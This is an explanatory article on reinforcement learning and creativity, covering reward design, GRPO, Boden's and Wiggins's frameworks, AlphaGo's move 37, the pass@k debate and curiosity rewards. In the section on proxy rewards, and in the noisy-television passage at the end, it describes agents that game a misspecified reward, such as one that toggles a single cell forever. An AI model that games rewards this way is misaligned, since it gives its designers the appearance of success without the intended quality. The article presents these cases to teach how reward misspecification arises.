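# Reinforcement learning, novelty and the problem of rewarding creative quality

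## How a learning agent can explore a space of ideas

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent tries an action, receives a number that rates the result, and adjusts itself so that highly rated actions become more likely. Its designers need a way to score what it does, but they do not have to show it the right answer in advance, so it can in principle find a chess move, a molecule or a sentence that no person has thought of.

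Whether such a discovery is worth having depends on the score. Writing a program that checks whether a poem is good is much harder than writing one that checks who won a game of Go. Long before language models could write poems, researchers in computational creativity, the field that uses computation to study creative behaviour, worked on how a system searches for ideas and tells good ones from bad. Much of their vocabulary carries over to reinforcement learning.

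### States, actions and rewards

A grid of 5 by 5 cells, each black or white, has 2²⁵ possible patterns, about 33.6 million. Nath and Dayan use grids of this size in *Computational Investigations of Human Creativity* to study how people produce and judge small pieces of art, because the setting is constrained enough to analyse.

Suppose an agent starts with a grid of 25 white cells and flips one cell at each step. The current grid is the agent's state, and the 25 possible flips are its actions. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that sets the probability of choosing each action. The reward function gives each outcome a number, and training pushes the agent toward outcomes with higher numbers.

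Mathematicians call this arrangement a Markov decision process and write it as (S, A, T, R), for the states, actions, transition probabilities and reward function. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action. "Markov" means that earlier states and actions don't affect these chances, so it makes no difference how an agent reached the present grid. On the grid the transitions are certain, since flipping a white cell always makes it black, but a robot's action may not always have the intended result.

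The agent aims for a high return, which combines all future rewards, often as a sum that gives later rewards less weight. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state if it follows its current policy. A grid that earns no reward can still have a high value if it is one flip away from a grid that earns a large reward. Solving the process means finding a policy that no other policy beats from any state.

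A learning agent has to balance exploration, trying actions whose value it doesn't know yet, against exploitation, repeating the best actions it has found so far. Weizmann USA's *Enriching Education* compares this to a bird choosing whether to keep eating from one cherry tree or fly off to look for a better one. The bird may miss a richer tree if it never leaves, but it will eat little if it keeps leaving. A simple compromise is to take the best action known so far most of the time and a random one otherwise. Language models explore by choosing each word at random, according to the probabilities their policy assigns, so the same request can produce different texts.

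The reward determines how much exploration is worthwhile. Suppose the agent earns 1 whenever a flip leaves the grid symmetric from left to right, and 0 otherwise. The blank grid is symmetric, and flipping its centre cell keeps it symmetric. An agent that discovers this can switch the centre cell on and off forever, earning 1 each time. No other policy earns more, although this one visits only two of the 33.6 million possible grids.

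### One training update

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, for its mathematical language model DeepSeekMath. For each request, the policy produces a group of outputs, a scorer gives each output a reward, and the group's average reward serves as a baseline. As *DeepDiver* (2025) describes the method, outputs that beat the average get a positive "advantage" and the rest get a negative one. GRPO avoids the extra computation of proximal policy optimization, an older method that trains a second network to estimate the baseline.

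Suppose the policy is now a network that colours a whole grid, one cell after another, and earns 1 for a symmetric grid and 0 for any other. It draws four grids, of which the first and the last are symmetric. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1, and their average is 0.5. The formula in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) is:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

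The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread, is also 0.5. The four advantages are therefore +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes the network more likely to repeat the choices that produced the first and last grids, and less likely to repeat those that produced the other two.

Clipping and a KL penalty keep the change small. Clipping removes the incentive to move the probability of a choice further in the rewarded direction once it has moved by a set margin in the same update. The KL penalty grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the model it started from.

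A success gets a larger advantage when fewer of the other grids succeed. If only one grid in four succeeds, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure gets about −0.58. But if all four fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the network learns nothing from the rewards.

The reward can teach the agent only about outputs it has produced, which seriously limits what the method can discover. A network that coloured its cells by tossing a coin would draw a symmetric grid about once in 1,024 attempts, and more than 99 percent of its groups of four would contain no success. Larger groups help, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that practitioners often run GRPO with far more samples per request than related methods, because the advantage depends entirely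 on how an output compares with the others in its group. The network may also generalise from the grids it has drawn to similar ones it has not.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

The British philosopher Margaret Boden (1936–2025) developed an account of creativity that applies to machines as readily as to people. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she counts an idea or object as creative if it is new, surprises people and has some value. "New" can mean new to the person or new to history. A twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a frayed sleeve is creative in the personal sense, even though Shakespeare made the comparison first. By the same standard, a grid can be new to an agent even if people have drawn it many times.

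Boden's central term is the conceptual space, the set of things that count as possible under the rules of a style, game or field. Some spaces are tiny. Players of noughts and crosses have long since made every possible move, while nobody will ever exhaust the sonnet. (The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors uses the same term for a geometric structure whose dimensions are qualities such as weight or pitch, whose points are objects and whose regions are concepts.)

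In *The Creative Mind*, first published in 1990, and in later work, Boden distinguished three ways of producing a new idea. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) gives the example of William Harvey's description of the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity finds new and valued things within an existing conceptual space, as a painter does when working in an established style. Transformational creativity changes the rules of the space so that things once impossible become possible. Chemists used to think of organic molecules as strings of carbon atoms, a rule that excluded rings. Friedrich von Kekulé changed the rule by proposing that benzene was a ring, which opened up aromatic chemistry.

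All three have small counterparts on the grid. If the style requires patterns to be symmetric from left to right, colouring the two left columns and the middle one determines the rest, so there are 15 free cells and 2¹⁵ = 32,768 acceptable grids. Laying a familiar cross over a familiar frame would be combination. Finding a symmetric grid that nobody had thought to draw, and that people liked, would be exploration. Transformation would be replacing the rule with another, such as one requiring patterns to look the same after half a turn. There are 8,192 grids that satisfy this new rule, and 7,680 of them, including the letter Z, were impossible under the old one.

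Boden concedes that the border between exploring and transforming is not sharp. Any rule change, however trivial, allows structures that the old rule excluded, so somebody has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental. Boden would count small adjustments as exploration. Artists and scientists, including those who at some point transformed their field, spend nearly all their working time exploring, so exploration is not a lesser activity.

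Boden found it easier to imagine a machine that produces new ideas than one that recognises good ones. In 2009 she thought combination was the hardest of her three kinds of creativity for a computer, because a program could produce novel combinations endlessly but lacked the knowledge of the world needed to tell which were interesting. Large language models have since supplied much of that knowledge, but judging which ideas are valuable is still difficult. Karl Sims's 1991 graphics program makes random changes to the rules that generate its images and shows a dozen results at a time, and a person chooses one or two to breed from. The program has no automatic score because Sims did not know which visual properties it should favour.

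The sculptor William Latham used a similar method but allowed only small changes, such as a different value for a number in the program. His images stayed recognisably in his style, while Sims's could lose any resemblance to their predecessors within a generation. In both cases the search shaped the images and a person judged them. To replace that person with a reward function, a designer would have to state aesthetic values exactly, which Sims could not do. Boden doubts that people can easily do this even for their own values, which are hard to put into words, change over time, differ between cultures and are disputed within them.

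### The Creative Systems Framework

Boden's account was informal. Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, objected that it blurred two sorts of rule, those that decide what belongs to a conceptual space and those by which a creator moves around in it. Wiggins separated them in a mathematical model, the Creative Systems Framework. In 2012 Ritchie, in *A closer look at creativity as search*, gave a simpler version, in which an exploratory creative system is a tuple of four parts, (P, N, V, Q):

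- P is the sub-universe, all the possible concepts of some broad kind. Here it is the set of all 5 by 5 grids. A concept can be an idea or a finished object.
- N is acceptability. It gives each concept a number from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the norms of the genre: 1 for a symmetric grid, say, and 0 for any other.
- V is evaluation. It gives each concept a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is.
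- Q is traversal, the method of search. It takes the concepts the system has reached so far and produces the next ones, and it may use N and V in doing so.

The conceptual space consists of the concepts whose acceptability passes a threshold, such as 0.5. Acceptability and evaluation need separate numbers because, as Ritchie says, a text can be recognisably a story and still be a poor one. Acceptability also differs from traversal, as Wiggins shows by comparing an expert organist, who can harmonise a chorale in the style of Bach at first sight, with a student who struggles to do it at all. Both follow the same rules of harmony but use very different techniques.

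The grid shows how much the separation matters. Suppose the agent starts from a blank grid, flips one cell at a time, and must keep the grid symmetric after every flip. It can change only the five cells of the middle column, because flipping a cell in any other column leaves the matching cell on the other side white and breaks the symmetry. The agent can therefore reach only 2⁵ = 32 grids. The other 32,736 symmetric grids are also acceptable, but neither longer training nor a better reward would let the agent reach them.

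Changing how the agent searches would let it reach every symmetric grid. If it could flip a cell and its mirror image in a single move, it would need at most 15 moves to reach any of them. It could also keep flipping one cell at a time and pass through asymmetric grids on the way, blackening one corner and then the other. Wiggins treats a change of search method as a kind of transformation that Boden's account had missed, though a smaller one than changing the rules of the space. It changes what one creator can do without changing the agreed rules.

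The lopsided grid is an example of what Wiggins calls aberration, which occurs when the search reaches concepts outside the conceptual space. Wiggins chose the negative word to reflect the hostility that changes to accepted style often meet in the arts. Aberration is perfect if all of these concepts are valued, productive if some are and pointless if none are. Wiggins would widen the rules to include the new concepts in the perfect case, correct the search in the pointless case, and revise both the rules and the search in the productive case.

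A system can also fail to find anything valued, which Wiggins calls uninspiration. Suppose a grid is good only if all four corners are black. There are 8,192 such symmetric grids, but the agent that can reach only 32 grids will find none of them. This is generative uninspiration, and the usual remedy is a different search. Now suppose a good grid must have a black top-left corner and a white top-right one. The conceptual space then contains no good grids, because no symmetric grid qualifies. This is conceptual uninspiration, and either the rules or the values have to change. If a good grid needs 26 black cells, no grid in the sub-universe qualifies. This is hopeless uninspiration, which only the designer can fix.

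All three diagnoses come from changing V, and each V here was made up arbitrarily. The framework includes evaluation but doesn't specify how to do it. Wiggins acknowledges this, calling the question of value fundamentally important but leaving it for another time.

### The framework as a Markov decision process

This resembles reinforcement learning, in which a policy searches and a reward evaluates. In *Creativity and Markov Decision Processes*, Lahikainen, Ady and Guckelsberger (2024) tried to make the resemblance exact, so that researchers could analyse any system built as a Markov decision process in Boden's terms instead of calling it creative on intuition. Their method translates such a process and a policy into a creative system. It is difficult to decide what should count as a concept, so they list eleven candidates and work out three in detail.

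| | States | Transitions | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| A concept on the grid | One pattern | One flip, with the patterns before and after | A whole sequence of flips and patterns |
| Acceptability | Whether the state belongs to the state space | How probable the transition is | How probable the sequence is |
| Evaluation | The agent's estimate of the state's value | The reward | The agent's estimate of the last state's value |
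| Can the agent change the conceptual space? | No | Yes, through its policy | Yes, through its policy |

In all three versions, traversal means following the policy for one step.

If concepts are states, the conceptual space is the state space, which the designer fixes. The agent can improve its search by changing its policy, but it cannot transform the space in Boden's sense. Aberration is also impossible, because no action leads out of the state space. For example, an agent whose states are the symmetric grids cannot draw a Z.

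The version with transitions behaves differently because a move's acceptability is its probability. Likely moves lie inside the conceptual space and unlikely ones outside. A policy that chooses evenly among the 25 flips gives each a probability of 4 percent, so with a threshold of 3 percent all of them are inside. Suppose training then raises the probability of the centre flip to 90 percent. The other 24 flips share the remaining 10 percent, about 0.4 percent each, so they fall outside the space, and flipping a corner is now an aberration. On this reading, an update like the one in GRPO changes the conceptual space whenever it pushes a move's probability across the threshold.

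Lahikainen and colleagues find some support for this in Boden, who describes conceptual spaces as styles of thinking, since a policy is in a sense an agent's style. They also recognise a drawback. In Wiggins's framework, the rules of a genre can change while everyone's technique stays the same, but here the rules cannot change unless the technique does. Acceptability in Wiggins's framework could also represent what a community agrees on, whereas here it is one agent's habit. The agent that has settled on its centre cell has become repetitive, and this counts as a transformation under the definitions. It does not count as transformational creativity, a term Lahikainen and colleagues reserve for changes that let in new and valued concepts. Much therefore depends on what "valued" means and on the thresholds, whose effects they leave for later study.

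They set aside the idea of treating whole policies as concepts, as Colin and colleagues had done in a 2016 mapping. The idea is appealing because reinforcement learning searches for better policies. But that search looks more like the higher level of Wiggins's framework, where a second system searches among possible versions of N, V and Q, which is how Wiggins describes transformational creativity.

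The mapping does not settle what the reward measures. Boden requires a creative idea to be new, surprising and valuable, while the framework has a single evaluation function. Lahikainen and colleagues assume that this function may or may not cover novelty and surprise, and they do not say which of these a reward or value function captures. They acknowledge that they therefore cannot say whether pursuing its reward leads an agent towards exploratory creativity at all, and for the agent with the blinking centre cell it does not.

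Novelty fits badly into a Markov decision process because the reward depends on the present state, the action and the next state, while the novelty of a grid depends on every grid the agent has drawn before. A designer who wants to reward novelty must therefore put a record of the past into the state. Linkola, Guckelsberger and Kantosalo noted in *Action Selection in the Creative Systems Framework* (2020) that the original framework did not treat novelty explicitly. They added a novelty function, which keeps a running model of the agent's history, alongside the functions for validity and value. Nath and Dayan likewise expect people's judgements of a pattern to depend on what they have seen before, and think a move may get part of its worth from the later moves it makes possible. Some designers also build in an intrinsic reward, which the agent gives itself for novelty, surprise or learning.

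Wiggins argues that surprise is an emotion in whoever receives the work, and so cannot be a property of the system that made it. If so, a reward for surprise needs a model of what an audience expects. Even if novelty, value and surprise could all be measured, someone would still have to decide how much novelty makes up for low value. Linkola and colleagues point out that creativity has no universal standard of optimality, whereas a Markov decision process defines its best policies exactly.

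### Rewards that stand in for quality

Designers who want good grids but cannot define "good" have to reward something else. The intended quality is what they want from the output, whether or not anyone can measure it. A proxy reward is a measurable stand-in for it. For example, designers could reward symmetry, on the guess that people tend to like symmetric patterns. Symmetry is still a proxy even though a program can check it without error.

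Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward function and the intended quality. The symmetry reward is misspecified even before training starts, because it gives full marks to a blank grid and none to an attractive Z. Reward hacking is behaviour that scores highly on the proxy reward but lacks the intended quality. The agent that switches its centre cell on and off forever is hacking the reward, because it gets as much reward as any policy can while producing only a blinking dot.

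An agent can hack a misspecified reward only if it finds outputs that the reward scores too highly. Suppose the reward wrongly gave a very high score to any symmetric grid with black corners. The agent that can change only the middle column would never reach such a grid, and its designers might think the reward was sound until they gave the agent a better way to search.

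## AlphaGo's move 37 and novelty when success can be checked

The rules of Go determine who has won, so a program can score a finished game without error. Researchers call a reward based on such an exact check a verifiable reward. The symmetry reward on the grid was also exact, but it was a proxy for another goal. When the goal is a program that wins at Go, the reward measures that goal directly.

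In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more of the board. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest professionals, and won four. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo, playing Black, placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to a white stone on the fourth. Go players call this a shoulder hit. Professionals rarely played one so high, because it lets the opponent take solid territory along the edge. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply and later resigned.

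### How AlphaGo chose the move

AlphaGo's first component was a policy network that learned to predict the moves of strong human players from about 30 million positions. This training was imitation and used no reward. The network assigns a probability to every legal move, and it gave move 37 a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

DeepMind then had a copy of this network play against earlier versions of itself. A win earned +1 and a loss −1, and training made the moves from won games more likely and the moves from lost games less likely. These self-play games also supplied the data for a second network, the value network, which predicts the winner from a single position.

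During a match, a tree search combined the parts. It ran a large number of simulations, each of which followed one line of play forward from the current position. At each step the simulation took the move with the highest score:

score = average result so far + c × prior × √(all visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

The prior is the probability from the network that imitates people, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. When a simulation reached a new position, AlphaGo evaluated it with the value network and with a fast playout to the end of the game, and used the result to update the averages of the moves that led there. After the last simulation, it played the move it had visited most.

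An example with invented numbers shows how a move with a tiny prior can get the highest score. Suppose results run from −1 to +1, c is 5, and untried moves start with an average of 0. The obvious move has a prior of 0.5, an average result of 0.1 and nearly all the visits. A move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 starts with a negligible score, which grows with the square root of the total visits. After about 50,000 simulations it reaches 0.11, just above the obvious move's score, and the search tries it. If the result is 0, the score halves and the search doesn't try the move again for a long time. If the result is 0.3, the move has the highest score by a wide margin and the search keeps returning to it. In AlphaGo's search, the prior, which reflected human habit, determined how soon move 37 was tried, and the predicted outcome determined whether the search kept returning to it.

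AlphaGo's reward depended only on whether it won. A win by half a point earned as much as a win by fifty, so near the end of a game AlphaGo often gave up points to make a win safer. It earned nothing extra for surprising moves. The unusual move came from a search for wins, and the reward did not favor staying close to human custom.

The win doesn't prove that move 37 was the best move available, or even a good one. The rules determine who won the game, but the strength of a move in the middle of it can only be estimated, because nobody can play out every continuation. A low prior isn't a sign of quality either. Lee won game four after a move to which AlphaGo's network had also given a probability of about 1 in 10,000, and the program's evaluation of its position was wrong for several moves afterwards.

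### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero used no human games. It started with only the rules of Go, chess or shogi and learned by playing against itself, at first with random moves. A single network produced move probabilities and predicted the winner. Searching ahead usually found better moves than the network's probabilities alone, so training adjusted those probabilities to match the search results more closely. Training also adjusted the network's predictions of the winner towards the actual results. The improved network then guided the next round of searches.

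Much of what AlphaZero learned this way was already familiar to people. McGrath and colleagues, in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts in the trained network, although nothing in its training encouraged human-like play. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for knowledge that AlphaZero has and people lack. They cite AlphaGo's move 37 as a prominent example of this kind of machine knowledge.

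They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a direction in the network's internal activity, the list of numbers the network computes for each position. To find one, they compare the line of play AlphaZero chose in a position with a worse line its search had considered, and look for a direction along which the chosen line scores at least as high at every step. Many directions may satisfy this, so they take the sparsest, which depends on the fewest numbers. They took the positions from AlphaZero's own games, at points where two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move, so the ideas involved were ones AlphaZero had learned late in training.

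Most of the directions were useless, and Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove them. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. They took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than a fifth of the relevant positions, trained it on examples of the concept, and tested it on new examples. It eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. For concepts that passed, fifty rounds of training on a small set of examples brought the early version to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 iterations to reach through self-play.

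The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and extracted the basic patterns of activity from each set. They kept a concept if the patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it more accurately than those from the human games, no matter how many patterns they used. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts. Passing the test shows that a concept fits AlphaZero's play better than a sample of human play, but some player may still have had the same idea.

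Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each first solved puzzles, usually four for each of three or four concepts, without being told what the concepts were. They next studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally attempted new ones on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
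| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the four grandmasters went from 25 percent correct to 47 percent. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, since there were only four players and the later puzzles may have been easier. Studying AlphaZero's solutions may also have primed the players to look for strange moves in general. "Correct" means the move AlphaZero chose, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero. The study did not test whether the grandmasters went on to win more games.

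One puzzle illustrates what they were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king, which justifies a detour that seems to waste time. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out better. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced. Players have long known how to provoke a weakness and how to sacrifice a queen. The novelty was in combining them here for a long-term advantage, with no immediate attack.

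### Exploration or transformation

Lahikainen and colleagues observe that people usually rely on intuition when they call systems such as AlphaGo creative. Boden's distinction allows a more definite judgment, but that judgment depends on which conceptual space one has in mind.

If the space is every position the rules allow, AlphaGo could only explore it. AlphaGo changed no rules, and move 37, a stone on the fifth line, was already legal. The space could instead be defined as accepted professional style, with each move judged by how likely a strong human would be to play it. Move 37 is then far outside the space, and in Wiggins's terms it is an aberration that proved valuable. But it is within AlphaGo's own style, because AlphaGo chose it over every other move after its search.

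It seems that AlphaGo explored the game and people transformed it. Go professionals adopted openings they had once taught students to avoid, such as an early invasion of the corner, after seeing AlphaGo and its successors play them, and this changed what counts as reasonable play. The chess concepts are a weaker case, because their ingredients were familiar and four players learning to recognise them does not amount to a change in how people play chess.

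### Does training find anything the starting model lacked?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has also become a standard way to train language models in mathematics and programming. The model writes its reasoning and an answer, and a program assigns a reward of 1 if the answer matches the known solution or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. GRPO or a similar method then uses these rewards to update the model.

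Unlike AlphaZero, which started from random play, a language model begins reinforcement learning already trained on an enormous amount of text. Starting from this base model makes the training feasible, since random strings of words would almost never earn a reward. It may also limit the search, because the model learns only from its own outputs, which at first are like the base model's. Researchers disagree about whether the model learns to find new solutions or only becomes more reliable at producing those it could already find.

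They test this with a measure called pass@k. The model makes k attempts at a problem and passes if at least one is correct, and the average over many problems gives the share it can solve within k attempts. In practice researchers draw a larger number of attempts, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate the chance that k attempts chosen from among them include a success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

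C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems once in a hundred attempts on average. Its pass@1 is 1 percent and its pass@256 is 92 percent. Training raises its success rate on the first problem to 90 percent and lowers it on the second to zero. Its pass@1 rises to 45 percent, but its pass@256 falls to 50 percent. The trained model is far more useful to somebody who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve the second problem.

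*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and problems with diagrams. The trained models solved more problems at small k, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. In one experiment, the researchers tracked a 7-billion-parameter model through GRPO training on competition mathematics. The table shows the percentages of problems solved.

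| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

With enough attempts, the base model solved 23 of the thirty problems in a 2024 mathematics competition. A trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. On a set of programming problems, the base model solved all but one of those the trained model solved.

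A model can reach a correct number through faulty reasoning, and this is more likely to happen at least once when it makes many attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems by hand. For the competition problems that the base model solved in less than 5% of attempts, they found at least one sound solution in five of six clear cases. They also measured how predictable the trained model's solutions were to the base model and found that the base model was already likely to write similar text, though this evidence is thinner because it comes from only two problems.

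Their explanation is that a language model chooses among far more possible actions than a Go player does. Outputs far from what the base model usually produces are mostly nonsense and receive no reward, so training reinforces successful outputs close to what it usually produces. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's worked solutions, did raise pass@k at every k they tested, because it introduced reasoning from outside the base model.

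Pass@k cannot show that a model would never produce a solution. Yue and colleagues concede that even random typing would succeed given an astronomical number of attempts, so they limit the comparison to practical numbers of attempts, up to 1,024. By the same reasoning, AlphaGo's imitation network could already produce move 37. If sampled 10,000 times in that position, it would have had about a 63 percent chance of playing the move at least once, but it had no way to evaluate whether the move was good. Making a rare good idea likely can be a real discovery, even if the model could already produce the idea.

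To beat Lee over a whole game, the imitation network would have had to pick strong moves more than a hundred times in a row, which no realistic amount of sampling would achieve. Long solutions that need many unlikely steps are therefore a good place to test whether reinforcement learning can take a language model beyond its starting point. Yue and colleagues suggest more training, better exploration and tasks in which the model acts repeatedly and sees the results. They leave open whether a model trained for longer would overtake the base model.

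In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at NVIDIA tried a longer run, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. They periodically reset the reference model used for the KL penalty. They reported that the trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it was given, and that the gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests, where the starting model was already strong, they saw the narrowing that Yue and colleagues describe.

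Others have changed the order of the problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), whose title responds to Yue and colleagues, uses training that follows a curriculum. This could plausibly help because GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, and practice on easier problems may lead to some successful attempts at a hard one.

In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on logic puzzles and tested it on very hard mathematics. The starting model had a pass@32 of 16 percent. Imitating a stronger model's puzzle solutions raised this to 23 percent, and reinforcement learning raised it to 29 percent. A variant that gave extra reward for correct solutions the model had been unlikely to write reached 36 percent. Maniparambil and colleagues conclude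 that the training made new problems solvable, contrary to the pattern Yue and colleagues found.

The first seven points of that gain came from distillation, which Yue and colleagues already accept as a way to extend a model. The remaining thirteen are better evidence, but thirty-two attempts are few. In the 2025 experiments, the base model often overtook the trained one only with more attempts than that, so the model as it was before reinforcement learning might still catch up. Maniparambil and colleagues also found that ordinary reinforcement learning mostly improved how the model carried out an approach and seldom changed which approaches it tried. The trained model proposed tentative ideas 70 percent less often and abandoned failing ones 80 percent less often, an example of the loss of variety that training often causes.

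The evidence so far suggests that short training runs on familiar kinds of problems mostly make existing abilities more reliable, and can narrow them. Longer or more varied training sometimes does more, but no one has yet shown how often.

### A counterexample that took minutes to check

In July 2026 an AI system helped to settle the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra about polynomial maps. These maps take several numbers and return the same number of outputs, each computed by adding and multiplying. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. If this determinant is a constant other than zero, the map can be undone near any point. According to the conjecture, it can then be undone everywhere by another polynomial map. In one dimension this is easy to prove, because a polynomial with a constant non-zero slope is a straight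 line.

The counterexample is a map in three dimensions:

F(x, y, z) = ( (1+xy)³z + y²(1+xy)(4+3xy), y + 3x(1+xy)²z + 3xy²(4+3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, which a short calculation confirms. Yet it sends three points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so nobody could recover the input from that output. A reader can check this with school arithmetic. At the second point, for example, xy is −3/2, so 1+xy and 4+3xy both equal −1/2, and the first output is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4.

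Finding the map was much harder, as the mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The map has degree seven, so its determinant could have had degree eighteen, with about 1,300 coefficients that all had to cancel. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find the map.

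The mathematician Levent Alpöge announced the map on July 20. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that he credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work leading to the map. Ramos and colleagues verified the map in the proof checker Isabelle, and other machine-checked versions appeared the same day. Abhishek Saha, a mathematician quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, thought the Jacobian conjecture was probably the biggest conjecture in which AI had played a significant role up to then.

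The result is new to history, but it doesn't settle the pass@k dispute. Fable worked on the problem when asked, long after its training had begun, and Alpöge, in crediting the model, does not trace the idea to anything it tried during reinforcement learning. The idea might have come from reasoning learned in training, from mathematics in the training text, from a long search while Fable worked on the problem, or from all of these.

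### What an exact check leaves out

The calculation that refutes the conjecture doesn't explain why the map works. Tao calls the original calculation a "massive miracle" and restates it using a simpler fact. A typical cubic polynomial is a product of three linear factors, so there are three ways to split it into one linear factor and one quadratic. Multiplying the two parts therefore sends three pairs to the same cubic. With suitable restrictions, this multiplication becomes the counterexample. One step still lacks a geometric explanation that satisfies Tao. A verifier would give the original formula and the restatement the same mark, although a mathematician learns much more from the restatement.

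A verifier also doesn't measure whether a result is interesting. A proof checker would accept a proof that 7,481 + 2,206 = 9,687 as readily as the refutation of a famous conjecture. People asked about the Jacobian conjecture because they already cared about the answer. If a training run rewarded any valid proof, a model could earn full reward by proving endless sums, so the designers have to choose which problems are interesting enough to include.

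In Go and chess, too, people supplied the aesthetic judgements. The European champion Fan Hui called move 37 beautiful, and Schut and colleagues use the same word for AlphaZero's queen sacrifice, partly because it breaks a principle that beginners learn. AlphaZero would have received the same reward for a dull win. Players who value beauty can enjoy the moves that such a search finds, but a move's beauty does not increase the reward.

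Progress may therefore be faster where success can be checked exactly. A program can check a million proofs overnight, but poems have to be scored some other way.

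## Agents rewarded for curiosity instead of quality

Designers who can't write down what makes a poem or a picture good could instead reward the agent for finding or learning something new. This intrinsic reward replaces the outside measure of quality. The hope is that an agent that keeps looking for new things to learn will come across valuable ones too.

### Compression progress

In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, bases a theory of beauty, art, science and even jokes on one such reward. A learner that knows a regularity in its data can store the data in fewer bits. Newton's law of gravity, for example, is a short rule that greatly shortens the description of any number of falling apples. Schmidhuber's agent stores everything it observes, keeps trying to compress this record, and earns a reward whenever its compressor improves:

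reward = bits the old compressor needs − bits the new compressor needs

Both numbers refer to the same past data. Suppose the agent has seen four of the 5 by 5 grids. Each has 25 cells, so storing all four cell by cell takes 100 bits. The compressor then learns that all four are symmetric from left to right. It now needs to store only the 15 free cells of each grid, or 60 bits in total (ignoring the few bits that state the rule), so the agent gets a reward of 40. If the cells had been random, no rule would have shortened them, so the grids would have taken 100 bits both times and the reward would have been zero.

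The reward runs out once the agent has learned the rule. The compressor encodes a fifth symmetric grid in 15 bits from the start and learns nothing more about symmetry from it. Schmidhuber defines an observation's beauty by how few bits the observer needs to encode it, and its interestingness by how fast that number is falling. A symmetric grid stays beautiful to this agent after it has stopped being interesting. A dark room and a screen of white noise are both boring, because the agent can soon predict the room completely and can never compress the noise.

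This definition of beauty deliberately leaves out pleasure from other sources, such as loving a song because it recalls a first kiss.

### The noisy television

A simpler method rewards the agent for its prediction errors, whether or not they shrink. Schmidhuber's first curious agents worked this way, and *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts that the flaw soon became apparent. Once the agent has learned about symmetry, a new symmetric grid carries 15 bits of surprise while a random grid still carries 25, so an agent rewarded for surprise will choose random grids forever.

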